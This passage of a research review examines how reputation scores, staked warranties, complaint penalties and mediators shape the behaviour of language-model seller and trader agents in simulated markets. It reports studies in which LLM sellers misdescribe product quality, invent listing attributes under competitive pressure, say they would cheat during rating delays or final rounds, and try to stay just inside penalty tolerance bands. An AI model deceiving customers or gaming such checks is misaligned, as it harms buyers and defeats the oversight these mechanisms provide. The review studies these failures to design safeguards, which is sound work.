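Changing the sellers' instructions had a much larger effect than making them recognisable. The researchers told some sellers to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and others to maximise the combined payoff of both. In markets with no other safeguards, both groups undertreated at most 6% of large problems, and their buyers earned between 4.4 and 6.4 a round, compared with 1.6 for staying out.

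The sellers paid for much of this. Those that aimed to maximise the combined payoff received an average price of about 3.40, less than the average cost of the right repair. They lost around 1 per round, so an operator would have to subsidise them. When they were recognisable, they also mistakenly did full repairs on 32% of small problems. Each of these repairs wastes 4 and benefits nobody, which conflicts with the sellers' goal.

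A goal like this could also replace reputation if buyers can see it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) works out the consequences for the same game played once. Undertreatment saves the seller 4 but costs the buyer 10, so a seller that maximises the combined payoff never does it. Buyers who know this can enter safely. Competition brings the price to 5, at which sellers earn 1 on average and buyers 5, even though the sellers still overcharge. This works without any record of past conduct, but the buyer has to know that the seller actually follows the stated goal, since a dishonest operator could publish one prompt and use another.

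Operators would also need a commercial reason to choose such a goal. A rule that sellers may charge only for the repair they performed could provide one. Under this rule in the experiment, fair-minded sellers earned 0.85 a round when anonymous and 1.15 when recognisable, while self-interested sellers earned 0.54 and 0.85. But the two kinds of seller operated in separate markets. Fair-minded sellers charged about 5.80 on average and self-interested ones less than 3, so in a shared market, buyers that choose by price would probably have gone to the self-interested sellers.

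## Online listings: ratings, complaint penalties and staked warranties

The GPT-5.1 buyers in the market for expert services knew only how sellers had treated them personally. Buyers in online shops can usually see a public rating too, and they rely on the seller's description because they cannot inspect the goods before paying. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether language-model sellers describe their goods honestly in such a shop. One let sellers back a claim with a stake, which they lost if a buyer proved the claim false. The other assumed that nobody could prove anything and penalised sellers based on complaints alone.

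### A stake on each claim

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built the first market, TruthMarketTwin, in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and each version of the market ran five times. Sellers chose each product's true quality and the quality they advertised, and the platform set the prices.

| | High quality | Low quality |
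|---|---|---|
| Cost to the seller | $4 | $2 |
| Price if advertised as such | $8 | $3 |
| Value to the buyer | $12 | $4 |

Buyers learn the true quality after paying, and then give the seller a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Everyone can see a seller's totals, but new ratings appear only after a delay.

In the second version, a seller can also attach a stake to a claim, $8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer can challenge a staked claim for $1, and wins the stake if the claim was false. The seller's profit on one unit is

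profit = price of the advertised quality − cost of the true quality − any stake lost to a challenge.

An honest high-quality sale earns the seller 8 − 4 = 4 and the buyer 12 − 8 = 4. If the seller passes off a low-quality product as high quality, the seller earns 8 − 2 = 6 and the buyer loses 4. If the seller staked that claim and the buyer challenges it, the seller ends up with 8 − 2 − 8 = −2 and the buyer with 4 − 8 + 8 − 1 = 3.

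A staked lie therefore earns 6 − 8p on average, where p is the chance of a challenge. Honesty earns more if p is above one quarter. A cheated buyer has good reason to challenge, because it pays 1 to win 8.

Sellers do not have to stake their claims, so a cheat can leave its false claims unstaked. Stakes therefore deter cheats only if buyers refuse unstaked claims of high quality. An honest seller then stakes all its claims, because it gets the money back, while a cheat cannot profitably imitate it. This works even in the last round and against a seller that has just reset its identity, because the stake is tied to the claim rather than the seller's identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out, however, that larger stakes can also make honest operation more expensive.

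### What a delay does to ratings

Ratings have to work through future sales, and a delay gives cheats more time. Suppose every buyer of company figures refuses a seller with a bad rating, but each rating takes k extra rounds to appear. A seller that starts cheating can then collect 10 cents in k + 1 rounds before buyers find out. Honesty pays if

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 10(1 − δᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − δ), so δᵏ⁺¹ ≥ 0.6.

Without a delay, the threshold for δ is the usual 0.6. A one-round delay raises it to about 0.77, and a five-round delay raises it to about 0.92.

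Lei and colleagues interviewed the sellers in the ratings-only market about such weaknesses, without storing the answers in the sellers' memory. In 16% of answers about delayed ratings, sellers said they would cheat during the delay. They said they would sell low quality in 43% of answers about the start of the market, when buyers knew nothing about them, and in all answers about a hypothetical final round. Each question described the opportunity to cheat and offered one exploitative and one honest option, so the answers are weak evidence of what sellers would do unprompted. However, the sellers also wrote more about deception in their reasoning during the last three rounds, which resembles the rise in negative ratings before eBay sellers leave the site.

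### Results with and without stakes

The table shows averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality sales | 216 | 365 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95 | 83 |
| Deceptive sales | 46 (13%) | 14 (3%) |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With stakes, there was less deception and both sides gained more, but the incentives in this market cannot explain the improvement. The buyers had $600 to spend each round and bought everything on offer, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. A selfish seller would have spent its whole $18 budget on nine low-quality units and advertised them all as high quality, for a profit of up to $54 a round, compared with $17 for the best honest mix. Sellers in the ratings-only market were still honest in 87% of sales, although ratings gave them no financial reason to be.

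Stakes gave sellers no financial reason to be honest either, because unstaked lies sold just as well as staked truths. The reported profits suggest that no cheat lost a stake, since the 14 deceptive sales earned exactly $84, or the full $6 each. Something else must have made the sellers more honest, possibly their instructions, which in this version spelled out the penalty for a misleading claim. A model might become more honest after reading such a warning, whether or not the penalty could affect it.

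Less deception also explains little of the rise in total gains. A deceptive sale mostly moves money from the buyer to the seller, and the two still gain $2 combined, while an honest high-quality sale creates $8. Sellers made 149 more honest high-quality sales in the market with stakes, enough to account for the whole increase of about $1,100. They left 8% of their production budgets unspent in that market, compared with more than a third in the ratings-only market. It is unclear why the option to stake a claim would lead sellers to produce more.

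The baseline is also uncertain. Lei and colleagues report 132 misdescribed units per run, or 26% of listings, for the ratings-only market in which they interviewed the sellers. That is about three times the number in the table. Because results vary this much and each version had five runs, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Sellers under financial pressure

Lei and colleagues then tested whether money troubles would lead sellers to cheat. At the start of a run, they posted one of three messages in a chat among the sellers. The first announced higher platform fees, which now took 50% to 65% of most sellers' revenue. The second reported that competitors had cut prices by 18% to 25%. The third warned that a loan payment of $8,400 was due in seven days, with only $2,100 in the account. Costs and prices in the game did not change.

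| Message | Deceptive sales: ratings only | Deceptive sales: with stakes | Buyers' gain: ratings only | Buyers' gain: with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,351 | $1,450 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,447 | $1,565 |

In the ratings-only market, sellers under pressure cheated far less than sellers in the earlier runs without pressure, who made 46 deceptive sales per run. The chat, which the earlier runs apparently did not have, is a more plausible cause than the pressure, since bad financial news is unlikely to make sellers more honest. No version combined a chat with ordinary news, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

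Whatever the cause, the chat produced much of the benefit that had seemed to come from stakes. Stakes raised buyers' gains by $709 without the chat, but by only $99 to $152 with it. Under the price-war message, the difference in deception was well within the variation between runs. Lei and colleagues suggest that stakes are weakest when competition squeezes profit margins. That may be true of real markets, but the margins here stayed the same.

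### Human buyers and staked claims

The buyers in TruthMarketTwin bought everything, so that market could not show whether buyers prefer staked claims. In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) report an earlier experiment with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. They conclude that staked claims limit deception.

*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a draft that appears to describe the same experiment, gives the details. Each participant shopped among seven automated sellers for up to seven rounds and could buy at most three products a round. Half saw only prices, brand names and ratings. For the other half, sellers could also stake their claims, and a staked product cost 12 instead of 10.

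A high-quality product was worth 14 to the buyer and a low-quality one 6. On an unstaked purchase, the buyer gained 4 if the claim was true and lost 4 if it was false. On a staked purchase, the buyer gained 2 either way, ignoring the small challenge fee, because a stake of 8 made up for the lower quality. A buyer who cares only about average gain should choose the staked product unless it is at least 75% sure that the unstaked claim is true. Stakes should therefore help new sellers most, since buyers have little other reason to trust them.

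The participants favoured staked products. A stake raised a product's sales by about 0.31 units per round, nearly twice the effect of one extra point of net rating. Sellers that staked also made their first sale more than three rounds earlier.

Even so, participants gained less in the market with stakes than in the one without. They had the same budget in both, but staked products were priced higher, so they could afford fewer products and sales fell by 11.4%. Some participants also challenged true claims and lost the fee. The experimenters chose to set the higher price, and TruthMarketTwin had no such price increase.

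The draft lists seven fixed strategies for the sellers, such as always cheating or being honest until the last round. Lei and colleagues describe the sellers in the earlier experiment as language models, but scripted sellers cannot change their behavior in response to stakes. The draft is therefore good evidence that people will pay for a staked claim, but little evidence on whether stakes make seller agents more honest.

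### When nobody can prove the claim

A stake is useful only if somebody can establish whether the seller's claim is true. In both of these markets, the software had access to the real quality of every product and settled each challenge correctly. A real platform usually cannot check whether a shirt is organic or a cream was clinically tested, and the buyer may never find out.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation. They built a simulated market from real catalogues with 3,350 brands and almost 800,000 products. Thirty merchants, each a language model representing one brand, wrote listings over five or six rounds. Each merchant saw its rivals' current listings and some of its own product's true attributes, and could add any other attributes it liked. The platform never saw the full product record, but Yang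 and colleagues used it to measure fabrication as the share of added attributes that the record did not support.

At first, the AI merchants were simply told to list only attributes that their product really had. Under competitive pressure, all four models (Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) still fabricated 63% to 80% of the attributes they added. Of six wordings, only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and penalties made a large difference, and only for two models. When the merchants had to beat their rivals, this warning reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini, but left Llama at 72% and Gemma at 81%.

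The competitive pressure consisted of further instructions that partly contradicted the request for honesty. One made beating competitors the merchant's only objective and required it to match or exceed what the top sellers listed. Another required it to ignore generic disclaimers. The experiment therefore shows only that a request for honesty often fails when other instructions conflict with it. But real operators may well give conflicting instructions.

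When the same four models acted as shoppers and chose between an honest listing and one with invented features added, they picked the dishonest one at least 80% of the time, and in many cases almost always.

### From complaints to a penalty

The platform sees only complaints. Some come from buyers that a seller has misled, and others from buyers that received exactly what the listing promised. Yang and colleagues describe the complaint rate D as

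D = p × H + q × (1 − H) + random noise.

The share of buyers misled, H, depends on how much the seller fabricates and how many buyers it reaches. A misled buyer complains with probability p, and any other buyer complains by mistake with probability q. The seller's reputation r runs from 0 to 1, which buyers see as zero to five stars. Buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so p falls as r rises.

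The simplest penalty lowers a seller's reputation by cD, where c is a constant. CARP, the rule that Yang and colleagues propose, instead lowers it by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The tolerance band τ exempts complaints up to a normal level from the penalty. The factor 1 + λr raises the penalty for sellers with better reputations, to compensate for the complaints that their trusting buyers do not make.

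Yang and colleagues set τ at 0.075, a false-complaint rate of 5% plus a margin of half that rate. They set λ at about 3.6, so a misled customer of an unknown seller is 4.6 times as likely to complain as one of a five-star seller. For example, suppose the two complaint probabilities are 92% and 20%, c is 1, and a lying seller misleads 70% of its buyers.

An honest five-star seller gets complaints from 5% of its buyers, which is below the top of the band (0.075), so CARP deducts nothing. The lying five-star seller gets complaints from 0.20 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 15.5% of its buyers, which is 0.08 above the band. CARP multiplies this excess by 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, for a penalty of 0.368. The seller drops from 5 stars to about 3.2 in one round. The table adds a lying seller with one star, assuming that p falls steadily enough for the factor 1 + λr to offset it exactly.

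| Seller | Complaint rate | Flat penalty | CARP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, five stars | 5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lying, five stars | 15.5% | 0.155 | 0.368 |
| Lying, one star | 38.9% | 0.389 | 0.541 |

The flat penalty lowers the honest seller's reputation by 0.05 every round. If a seller regains a quarter of its missing reputation each round, the honest seller settles at four stars, where recovery and penalty balance. Raising c until the flat penalty matches CARP's for the five-star liar would leave the honest seller at about 2.6 stars, so no single value of c both spares honest sellers and deters trusted liars.

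The flat penalty is also too lenient on sellers with good reputations. In the example, the one-star liar loses two and a half times as much as the five-star liar, although both mislead the same share of buyers and the five-star seller probably reaches more of them. CARP reduces this ratio to about one and a half.

The platform can estimate τ from the lowest complaint rates in the market, as long as those belong to honest sellers. If nearly every seller lies, as these models did when lying was free, the lowest rates come from the sellers who lie least, and the band becomes too wide. The platform cannot estimate λ from complaints because it does not know which buyers were misled. Yang and colleagues assume a rate at which scrutiny falls with reputation and leave measuring it to audits.

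### Other ways to score complaints

Platforms already have several formulas for turning feedback into a score, and each has a characteristic weakness.

The Beta reputation score is roughly the share of past deals that went well. With g good and b bad outcomes, it equals (g + 1)/(g + b + 2). A seller with a long honest record can therefore cheat many buyers before its score falls much. If a seller with 500 good outcomes then cheats 20 buyers and all of them complain, its score is still 96%, while a new seller that does the same has a score of under 5%.

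A moving average gives more weight to recent complaints. If the latest round counts for 30% and the previous average for 70%, only 17% of an old score remains after five more rounds. The score quickly reflects a change in behavior, but old complaints also lose weight quickly, so a cheat can recover its score by behaving well for a while.

Change detection adds up how far complaints exceed an allowance each round and reacts when the total crosses a limit. With an allowance of 7.5 percentage points and a limit of 20, the five-star liar from the example adds 8 points per round, so it loses nothing until its total crosses the limit in the third round.

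Yang and colleagues compared these rules by the share of normal sales that an honest seller kept.

| Rule | Honest sales kept |
|---|---|
| CARP | 100% |
| Beta score | 96% |
| Moving average | 96% |
| Change detection | 96% |
| Strong flat penalty | 91% |
| CARP without the tolerance band | 89% |

The last row shows that the tolerance band is what protects honest sellers. Without it, CARP is worse for them than the flat penalty because it penalizes trusted sellers more severely.

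CARP also did best for all four models on a combined measure of harm to buyers and losses to honest sellers. It protects buyers partly by steering them away from sellers with few stars, whose false claims then reach fewer people even if they never stop making them. But under every rule compared, merchants also received a reminder whenever their score fell, and the reminder had a large effect of its own.

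### Does the penalty make sellers honest?

Lost sales can lead a merchant to stop lying only if it recognises that the lies caused the loss. The merchants knew that their sales depended on their reputation, but nobody told them that false claims would damage it.

Yang and colleagues sent a merchant a short message, called SPARC, after any round in which its reputation had fallen. The message said that the merchant's score and sales had dropped, that whatever it had changed in its last listing was hurting it, and that it should reverse that change. It did not mention honesty or false claims. To separate the effects of the penalty, the message and the interruption itself, the researchers compared four versions of the market. Two used a placebo, a message of similar length about the listing's organisation and wording, sent in the same rounds as SPARC.

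| Penalty | Message | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point |
| No | Placebo | Between 4 points more and 2 points less |
| Yes | Placebo | About the same as with the placebo alone |
| Yes | Reminder | 17 to 62 points less than with the placebo alone |

The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote, although it reduced their sales. When the reminder stayed in the merchant's notes for the rest of the run (last row), it reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two, which had fabricated less to begin with. Merchants who saw the reminder only in the round after a loss removed their false claims, recovered their reputation and then started lying again.

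Explaining the rule in advance worked less well than the reminder. In another version, every round's instructions stated that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Many merchants then wrote that they should withdraw a claim that had hurt them, but fabrication stayed near 50%. With the reminder, it fell to between 6% and 31%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, because they had been penalised for lying. The evidence for this is incomplete. Besides reporting a loss, the reminder identified its cause and ordered merchants to undo it, while the placebo did neither. A fifth version, with the reminder but no penalty, would have shown whether merchants obey such an order even when lying has brought them no loss. Without it, the safest reading is that a loss changes these models' behaviour only when something connects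 the loss to their own conduct.

A platform can therefore protect buyers more easily than it can make sellers honest. It controls its ratings and search results, so it can steer buyers away from a seller with too many complaints regardless of the seller's reasoning. Making the seller honest requires access to that reasoning. The platform could send the reminder with each reduced rating, but an operator that profits from false claims could filter it out.

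### When complaints become too noisy

The tolerance band also gives cheats some room. A seller that keeps its complaint rate at exactly τ pays no penalty, however often it does so. The share of buyers it can safely mislead is

(τ − q)/(p − q),

where p and q are again the chances that a misled buyer and any other buyer complain. With q at 5% and τ at 7.5%, this gives the following limits.

| Misled buyers who complain | Buyers a seller can mislead without penalty |
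|---|---|
| 92% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 7.5% or fewer | All of them |

CARP stops working when misled buyers are hardly more likely to complain than satisfied ones, because a seller can then lie to every buyer and still have a normal complaint rate. The problem is worst for trusted sellers, whose buyers complain least. In the worked example, a five-star seller can mislead 17% of its buyers without penalty, compared with 3% for an unknown seller. The factor 1 + λr does not help, because the excess it multiplies is zero.

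More false complaints have a similar effect, because the platform has to widen the band to protect honest sellers. Yang and colleagues calculate that the harm from a perfectly calculating liar rises from 2.3% to 12.5% when the false-complaint rate rises from 5% to 20%.

The language models were much worse than a perfect calculator at staying just inside the band. When Yang and colleagues told merchants about the band and instructed them to do this, the merchants overshot, fabricated 47% to 77% of their additions and lost their reputations. They still misled 24% to 35% of buyers under CARP and 52% to 71% under change detection. More capable models may find the edge of the band more accurately, which would reduce the harm per sale but let them keep misleading buyers indefinitely.

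Rivals could also use false complaints to push an honest seller above the band. A seller with a complaint rate of 5% would exceed it if a competitor arranged false complaints equal to another 3% of the seller's sales. Yang and colleagues did not test organised false complaints, and they name collusion among merchants as a subject for future work.

### Newer models as sellers

Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind those that companies now deploy. The deception rates in these studies are therefore a poor guide to current agents, and newer results vary widely between models.

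*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and several newer ones. Each model first had to show that it knew what a customer was owed, such as a refund, and then dealt with that customer under instructions that gave the company a financial reason to refuse. Some models rarely made false claims under this incentive alone, while others did so in several of the eight kinds of business tested.

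In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of real data tools. Ten tools that retrieve data from Amazon competed for buyers, as did ten for Instagram. The sellers rewrote their tools' descriptions for 19 rounds and were instructed only to get their tool selected more often. The market had no ratings, complaints or stakes.

Sellers running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly added claims that their own sample of the tool's output supported. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of the claims in the final descriptions lacked this support. The descriptions became so similar that buyers mostly chose the first tool listed. On Amazon, the share of questions for which buyers chose a tool that could answer fell from 89% to about 30%, close to random choice.

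In a shorter rerun, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tool returned was enough to make Gemini's exaggeration mild. Yang and colleagues' merchants had ignored similar requests, but they had also received conflicting orders and ran on older models. In a market open to every model and operator, there is no guarantee that models will show restraint or that operators will include the sentence.

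Some platforms can check claims directly. A platform for data tools can observe the tools running, and Tang and colleagues suggest that it should show buyers which fields each tool actually returns. Records of those runs would also provide the proof needed for a staked warranty, at least for goods whose quality a computer can measure.

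## An eighteen-agent barter market with cheaters entering

A platform can easily check deliveries when the goods are identical units that its own software moves between traders. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (July 2026) simulated such a market and added more and more cheaters. Traders could already remember their partners and talk to each other, so Ng and Shen were testing what a public score adds to memory and gossip. They also tested other mechanisms, including a guarantee that both sides of a swap deliver.

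### The economy

Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods for 200 rounds. Six agents produced each good, and agents gained nothing from consuming their own. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to a trader that needed it. Each agent was told that it should maximise its own total and had no obligation to cooperate.

An agent that makes two units, swaps them for one unit of each of the other two goods and consumes both earns 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. Without trade, it can only lose its production costs. At the start of each round, 20% of leftover goods spoil, with rounding that makes a single leftover unit disappear.

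The market has no money. A trader proposes a swap to a neighbour, which can accept, refuse, or take the goods and deliver nothing. This is a trust game in which the proposer takes the risk. In a one-unit swap, an honest partner gains 3 and gives up a unit worth 1, for a profit of 2. A cheat keeps its unit and gains 3, while the proposer loses 1. If two traders met every round and one breach ended their dealings, honesty would be at least as profitable as cheating if δ were at least 1/3, well below the threshold of 0.6 for the company figures.

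Each agent had seven to nine neighbours, including at least three producers of each good it needed. In most versions of the market these links never changed, so the same traders kept meeting. Each agent saw how often each past partner had cheated it, along with the details of the last five rounds. It could also send private messages to neighbours and post public ones. Even the market with no added mechanism therefore had direct reciprocity and gossip.

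### A score that moves slowly

In one version, the software also published a score for every agent. The score started at 1 and changed after each trade:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for a completed trade and 0 for a breach. An agent that does nothing but cheat has a score of 0.90 after one breach, 0.73 after three and 0.35 after ten. Its score does not drop below one half until the seventh breach.

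A score of 0.90 is enough to identify a cheat if everyone else is perfectly honest, but traders may well read it as a good score. If the probability that they deal with an agent equals its score, a single breach reduces the agent's trade by a tenth at first, and by less as its score recovers. Honesty is then in the agent's interest only if δ is at least about 0.91. If the latest outcome counted for half of the score instead of a tenth, the threshold would be about 0.67.

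*Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* studies seller scores that average the ratings from a fixed number of past sales. Averaging over more sales, which also makes the score slower to change, tends to make patient sellers more truthful but higher-quality sellers less truthful.

When a score adjusts slowly, a seller might also be tempted to build up a good record and then exploit it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, studied this with the same kind of weighted average. They found that when the score adjusts slowly enough, such cycles earn no more than holding the score at one well-chosen level, although they can earn more when demand is seasonal.

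In their model, undetected lies do not enter the record, which inflates the score. If a seller lies about half of its bad goods and buyers detect half of those lies, the score settles at 0.67 instead of 0.50. The barter market did not have this problem, because its software could observe every breach.

### From no cheaters to almost half the market

The first 50 rounds had no planned cheaters. Four entered in round 51, four more in round 101 and eight more in round 151, which brought them to 16 of 34 traders. The cheaters followed a fixed program that produced goods only as bait and always cheated. Losing reputation could not deter them, so the score could help only by letting honest traders avoid them.

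The table gives the average earnings of an honest trader in each period.

| Added mechanism | No cheaters | 4 of 22 | 8 of 26 | 16 of 34 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choosing one's links | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
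| Public score | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

With no added mechanism, honest traders earned only 11% less in the last period than in the first, although almost half the market was cheating by then. Traders in this market could recognise a cheat and refuse its next offer, unlike the anonymous traders in Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem.

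### Why the score added so little

Honest traders earned 104 less over the whole run with the score than with no added mechanism. A third of that gap appeared in the first 50 rounds, when there were no planned cheaters to expose. That early gap may have been luck, or the extra information may have distracted the agents. Earnings then fell from their first-period level by 10% with the score and 11% without it, so the score seems to have offered little protection.

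Ng and Shen do not explain this result, so any explanation is conjecture. The most likely one is that traders already knew what the score showed. After one breach, a victim's own notes showed that the partner had cheated in every trade, while the public score was still 0.90. If a cheat robbed each of its eight honest neighbours once, its score would fall to 0.43, but too late to warn any of them.

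Warnings also had little damage to prevent. If earnings with no added mechanism had stayed at their first-period level, they would have totaled 1,272, only 63 more than the actual total. Even a perfect warning system could hardly have added more than that unless it also increased trade among honest agents.

A human experiment had a similar result. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016), 156 people played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of six. In each of 40 rounds, each person played two others drawn at random. In some groups, people saw only their own results, and in others they saw everyone's. Cooperation did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group.

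The theory being tested predicts that shared information lowers the required δ from 0.71 to 0.50, because news of a breach can reach a future partner before the cheater does. If every pair met in every round, the two thresholds would be the same. The barter traders were probably close to that case, since with no added mechanism each made roughly five to seven trades per round and had only seven to nine original neighbours.

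Another possibility is that the agents used the score poorly. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), language-model buyers chose among 12 sellers of used cars. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings and cheats' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. When half the sellers were cheats, telling buyers to check each listing's price and description against the seller's reputation cut the cheats' share of revenue by about 30%.

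### Cutting links to cheats

In the market with the second-highest total, traders saw the public scores and could also cut a link to a neighbour and request one with someone else. Being able to change partners was the main difference from the score-only market. Honest traders earned 1,352 in total, compared with 1,105 with the score alone, and their earnings barely changed as cheaters entered.

Traders in the score-only market could already refuse a cheat's offers. Being able to change links may have helped because traders could replace a useless neighbour with an honest one. Cutting the link would also have stopped the cheat's private messages and proposals from filling the prompt. The experiment did not separate these effects, and 56 points of the gap between the two markets had appeared before any cheaters entered.

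Still, the result fits RepuNet, where agents isolated exploiters, and it fits experiments with people. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* summarises research in which people dropped partners who defected. Cooperation still declined over time, but less than in fixed networks. Corten and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing partners helped cooperation only if people could do it frequently.

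### Guaranteed exchange

Mediation produced the highest earnings. As in CoopEval, the agents voted on the mediator's rules before trading began, and software then ran the mediator free of charge. When both sides of a swap delegated it to the mediator, the software completed both deliveries, so neither side could cheat. The instructions suggested a rule that cancelled the swap if only one side delegated.

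Under that rule, a trader that delegates can safely deal with a stranger or a known cheat, even in the last round. It gains 2 if its partner also delegates and loses nothing on the swap if the partner does not. If the partner is honest with probability h, a direct one-unit swap gains the proposer 2h − (1 − h) = 3h − 1 on average, so it is worth proposing only if h is above one third.

Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that the option to delegate deterred cheating. Agents may also have dealt directly only with partners they already trusted.

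Protection from the planned cheaters can explain at most part of the result, because honest traders were already earning 41 more with mediation before any cheaters entered. Their earnings also rose as the number of cheaters grew. The mediated market completed fewer trades, 8,330 compared with 12,563 with no added mechanism, but honest traders' combined earnings per trade were about 3.4 with mediation and 1.7 without. A perfect one-unit swap creates 4. Traders without a mediator seem to have wasted more, perhaps by producing goods that spoiled.

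In a second phase, adversarial agents running the same model tried to disrupt the mediated market. The strongest disruption cut honest traders' gains by 13.3%. They still gained more than traders in the market with no added mechanism had gained against the simpler cheaters.

Guarantees can partly replace reputation in real markets too. *Reputation and Regulations* found that buyer protection on eBay reduced how much extra buyers paid sellers with a reputation badge. The protection also improved sellers' quality, drove out some low-quality sellers and raised total welfare by an estimated 2.9%.

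Jin, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2013) argued that protection can attract dishonest sellers and encourage cheating, and found supporting evidence from Eachnet, a Chinese counterpart of eBay. The barter mediator avoids this because a cheat gains nothing from a cancelled swap. But a mediator has to control and check both deliveries, which is much harder for a repaired program than for a unit of good A.

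### Why contracts reduced trade

Under the contract rules, two traders could sign an agreement to deliver, and a trader that broke it paid the other 6. In a one-unit swap, a cheat would end up with 3 − 6 = −3 instead of the 2 from honest trade. Its victim would end up with 6 − 1 = 5, more than if the cheat had delivered. Honest traders therefore had good reason to sign, even with a partner who seemed likely to cheat.

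The market completed 2,717 trades, less than a quarter as many as with no added mechanism. Agents created 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let 725 expire. They broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due, or 21.3%.

Ng and Shen blame the number of steps in each contract, agents' fear of the penalty, and the loss of trust after breaches. The first explanation is plausible, because every step gave an agent another chance to refuse or do nothing. Fear of the penalty makes sense only if agents thought they might break a contract by accident, perhaps by promising the same unit twice. Loss of trust is harder to accept, because victims received more than an honest swap would have given them.

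The paper does not report how many of the breaches came from the planned cheaters. Ordinary agents may have committed some of them, since *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents tend to break contracts when it is convenient.

Contracts did less damage than the fall in the number of trades suggests. Honest traders earned only 6.5% less than with no added mechanism, so they must have made fewer but larger swaps. They were also slightly ahead in the last period (287 against 283), when cheaters were most common. Contracts may therefore have protected them somewhat, while slowing trade. In the tests by Tewolde and colleagues, contracts and mediators were both among the most effective mechanisms, but agents did not have to negotiate a new contract for every exchange.

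The court and paid punishment did much worse. A victim could pay 1 to file a complaint with the court, while under paid punishment any trader could spend 1 to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen say that agents were reluctant to use either one. But that reluctance doesn't explain why earnings were more than a third lower even before any cheaters entered, since an unused punishment costs nothing. Perhaps ordinary agents punished one another, or traded less because they feared being punished. Such options can make people worse off too. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, theft, and the social formation of property*, found that optional private protection tended to worsen outcomes in a laboratory economy where theft was free.

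### One run with one model

Each total in the table comes from a single run on a new random network, so small gaps in the ranking, including the gap of 25 between contracts and the public score, are little evidence of a real difference. In the second phase, a weak attempt at disruption raised honest traders' earnings by 14%, which gives some idea of how unpredictable these markets are. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs accidentally helped trade, but without repeated runs, the increase could also be due to chance.

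Language-model agents vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined 60,000 attempts at tasks and found that success rates from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Some variation remained even at a temperature of 0, the setting that should make a model's output most predictable, and the barter agents ran at 0.7. In a market, early accidents can also affect which traders trust each other later.

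If the totals of identical markets had a standard deviation of 100, a replication would need roughly 15 runs of each market for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 104, the gap between the public score and no added mechanism. Detecting mediation's lead of 347 would take only a few runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used 30 runs with different random seeds for its simulation of an online forum.

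The ranking could also change with the model. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) put nine models in the same networked prisoner's dilemma and found markedly different levels of cooperation. In a price-competition game in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten and colleagues), 87% of firms running Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, but none running Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

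A good replication would use several current models and test every mechanism on the same set of random networks. It would also include 200-round markets without planned cheaters, to separate the harm cheaters do from changes as agents gain experience. Researchers could test whether the score failed because it changed too slowly by giving the latest trade more weight and recording whether agents refuse to trade with cheaters they have not yet met.

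## Reputation when an agent can discard its identity

The cheaters in Ng and Shen's barter market kept their names for the whole run, but on an open network, an operator can abandon a name with a bad reputation and register a new one. This identity reset, called whitewashing, defeats personal memory, gossip and public scores because all three are tied to the old name.

### What a new name has to cost

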